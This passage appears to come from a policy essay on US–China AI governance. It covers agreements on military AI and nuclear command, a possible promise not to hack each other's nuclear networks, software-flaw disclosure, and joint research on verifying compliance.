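Governments could instead agree on how they will use their advantages, without limiting which ones they have. The United States and China have already made some agreements about conduct. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) mentions one from November 2024 on AI in nuclear command. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree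 to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a broader agreement from November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. An outsider could hardly check compliance, because an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is technically involved, and a government could add an officer's approval to the records afterwards.

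Two governments could make a more specific promise not to break into each other's nuclear command networks. Neither would have to admit inspectors, since each could search its own network for intruders. Both would also benefit if their leaders had less reason to fear losing control of their weapons in a crisis.

But proving a violation would be difficult. The victim would have to show where and how it found the intruder, which could reveal other weaknesses in the network. The accused government could deny responsibility or claim that hackers had imitated its methods. A government would also be most tempted to break the promise in a crisis, when disabling the network might prevent a nuclear attack.

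The promise could still reduce the risk of an accident if both governments meant to keep it. Each could order its hackers to stay out of systems that might be part of nuclear command, and tell them what to do if they entered one by mistake. The victim could use the new incident channel to ask for an explanation before assuming an attack was coming.

Governments could also promise to report flaws in certain software, such as the programs that run hospital equipment. The US disclosure process already favours reporting, and patches would be some evidence of compliance. But Chinese rules are an obstacle, because a company that sold the product in China would have to pass an American report on to the Chinese government within 48 hours. American agencies might want China to exempt these reports before agreeing to the promise.

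Neither government could be sure that the other was reporting every flaw it found, but each could look for signs of withholding. Suppose American researchers find 100 flaws in hospital software, and in earlier years Chinese researchers had independently reported about 30% of the flaws that Americans found. If China has reported only five of the 100, it may be keeping some secret, or it may have searched less this year or searched different programs. The United States could respond by reporting fewer flaws, but that would make American hospitals that use the same software less safe.

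The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a more modest exchange, in which the two countries share some information on emerging threats and how to test models for dangerous abilities. This would require less trust, because each government could choose what to share and try the other's tests on its own models. Researchers from both countries are also working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for more research and testing to find methods both governments could accept. Daley cites the precedent of scientists who spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests before governments agreed on a comprehensive ban, but warns that AI is changing too quickly to allow that much time.
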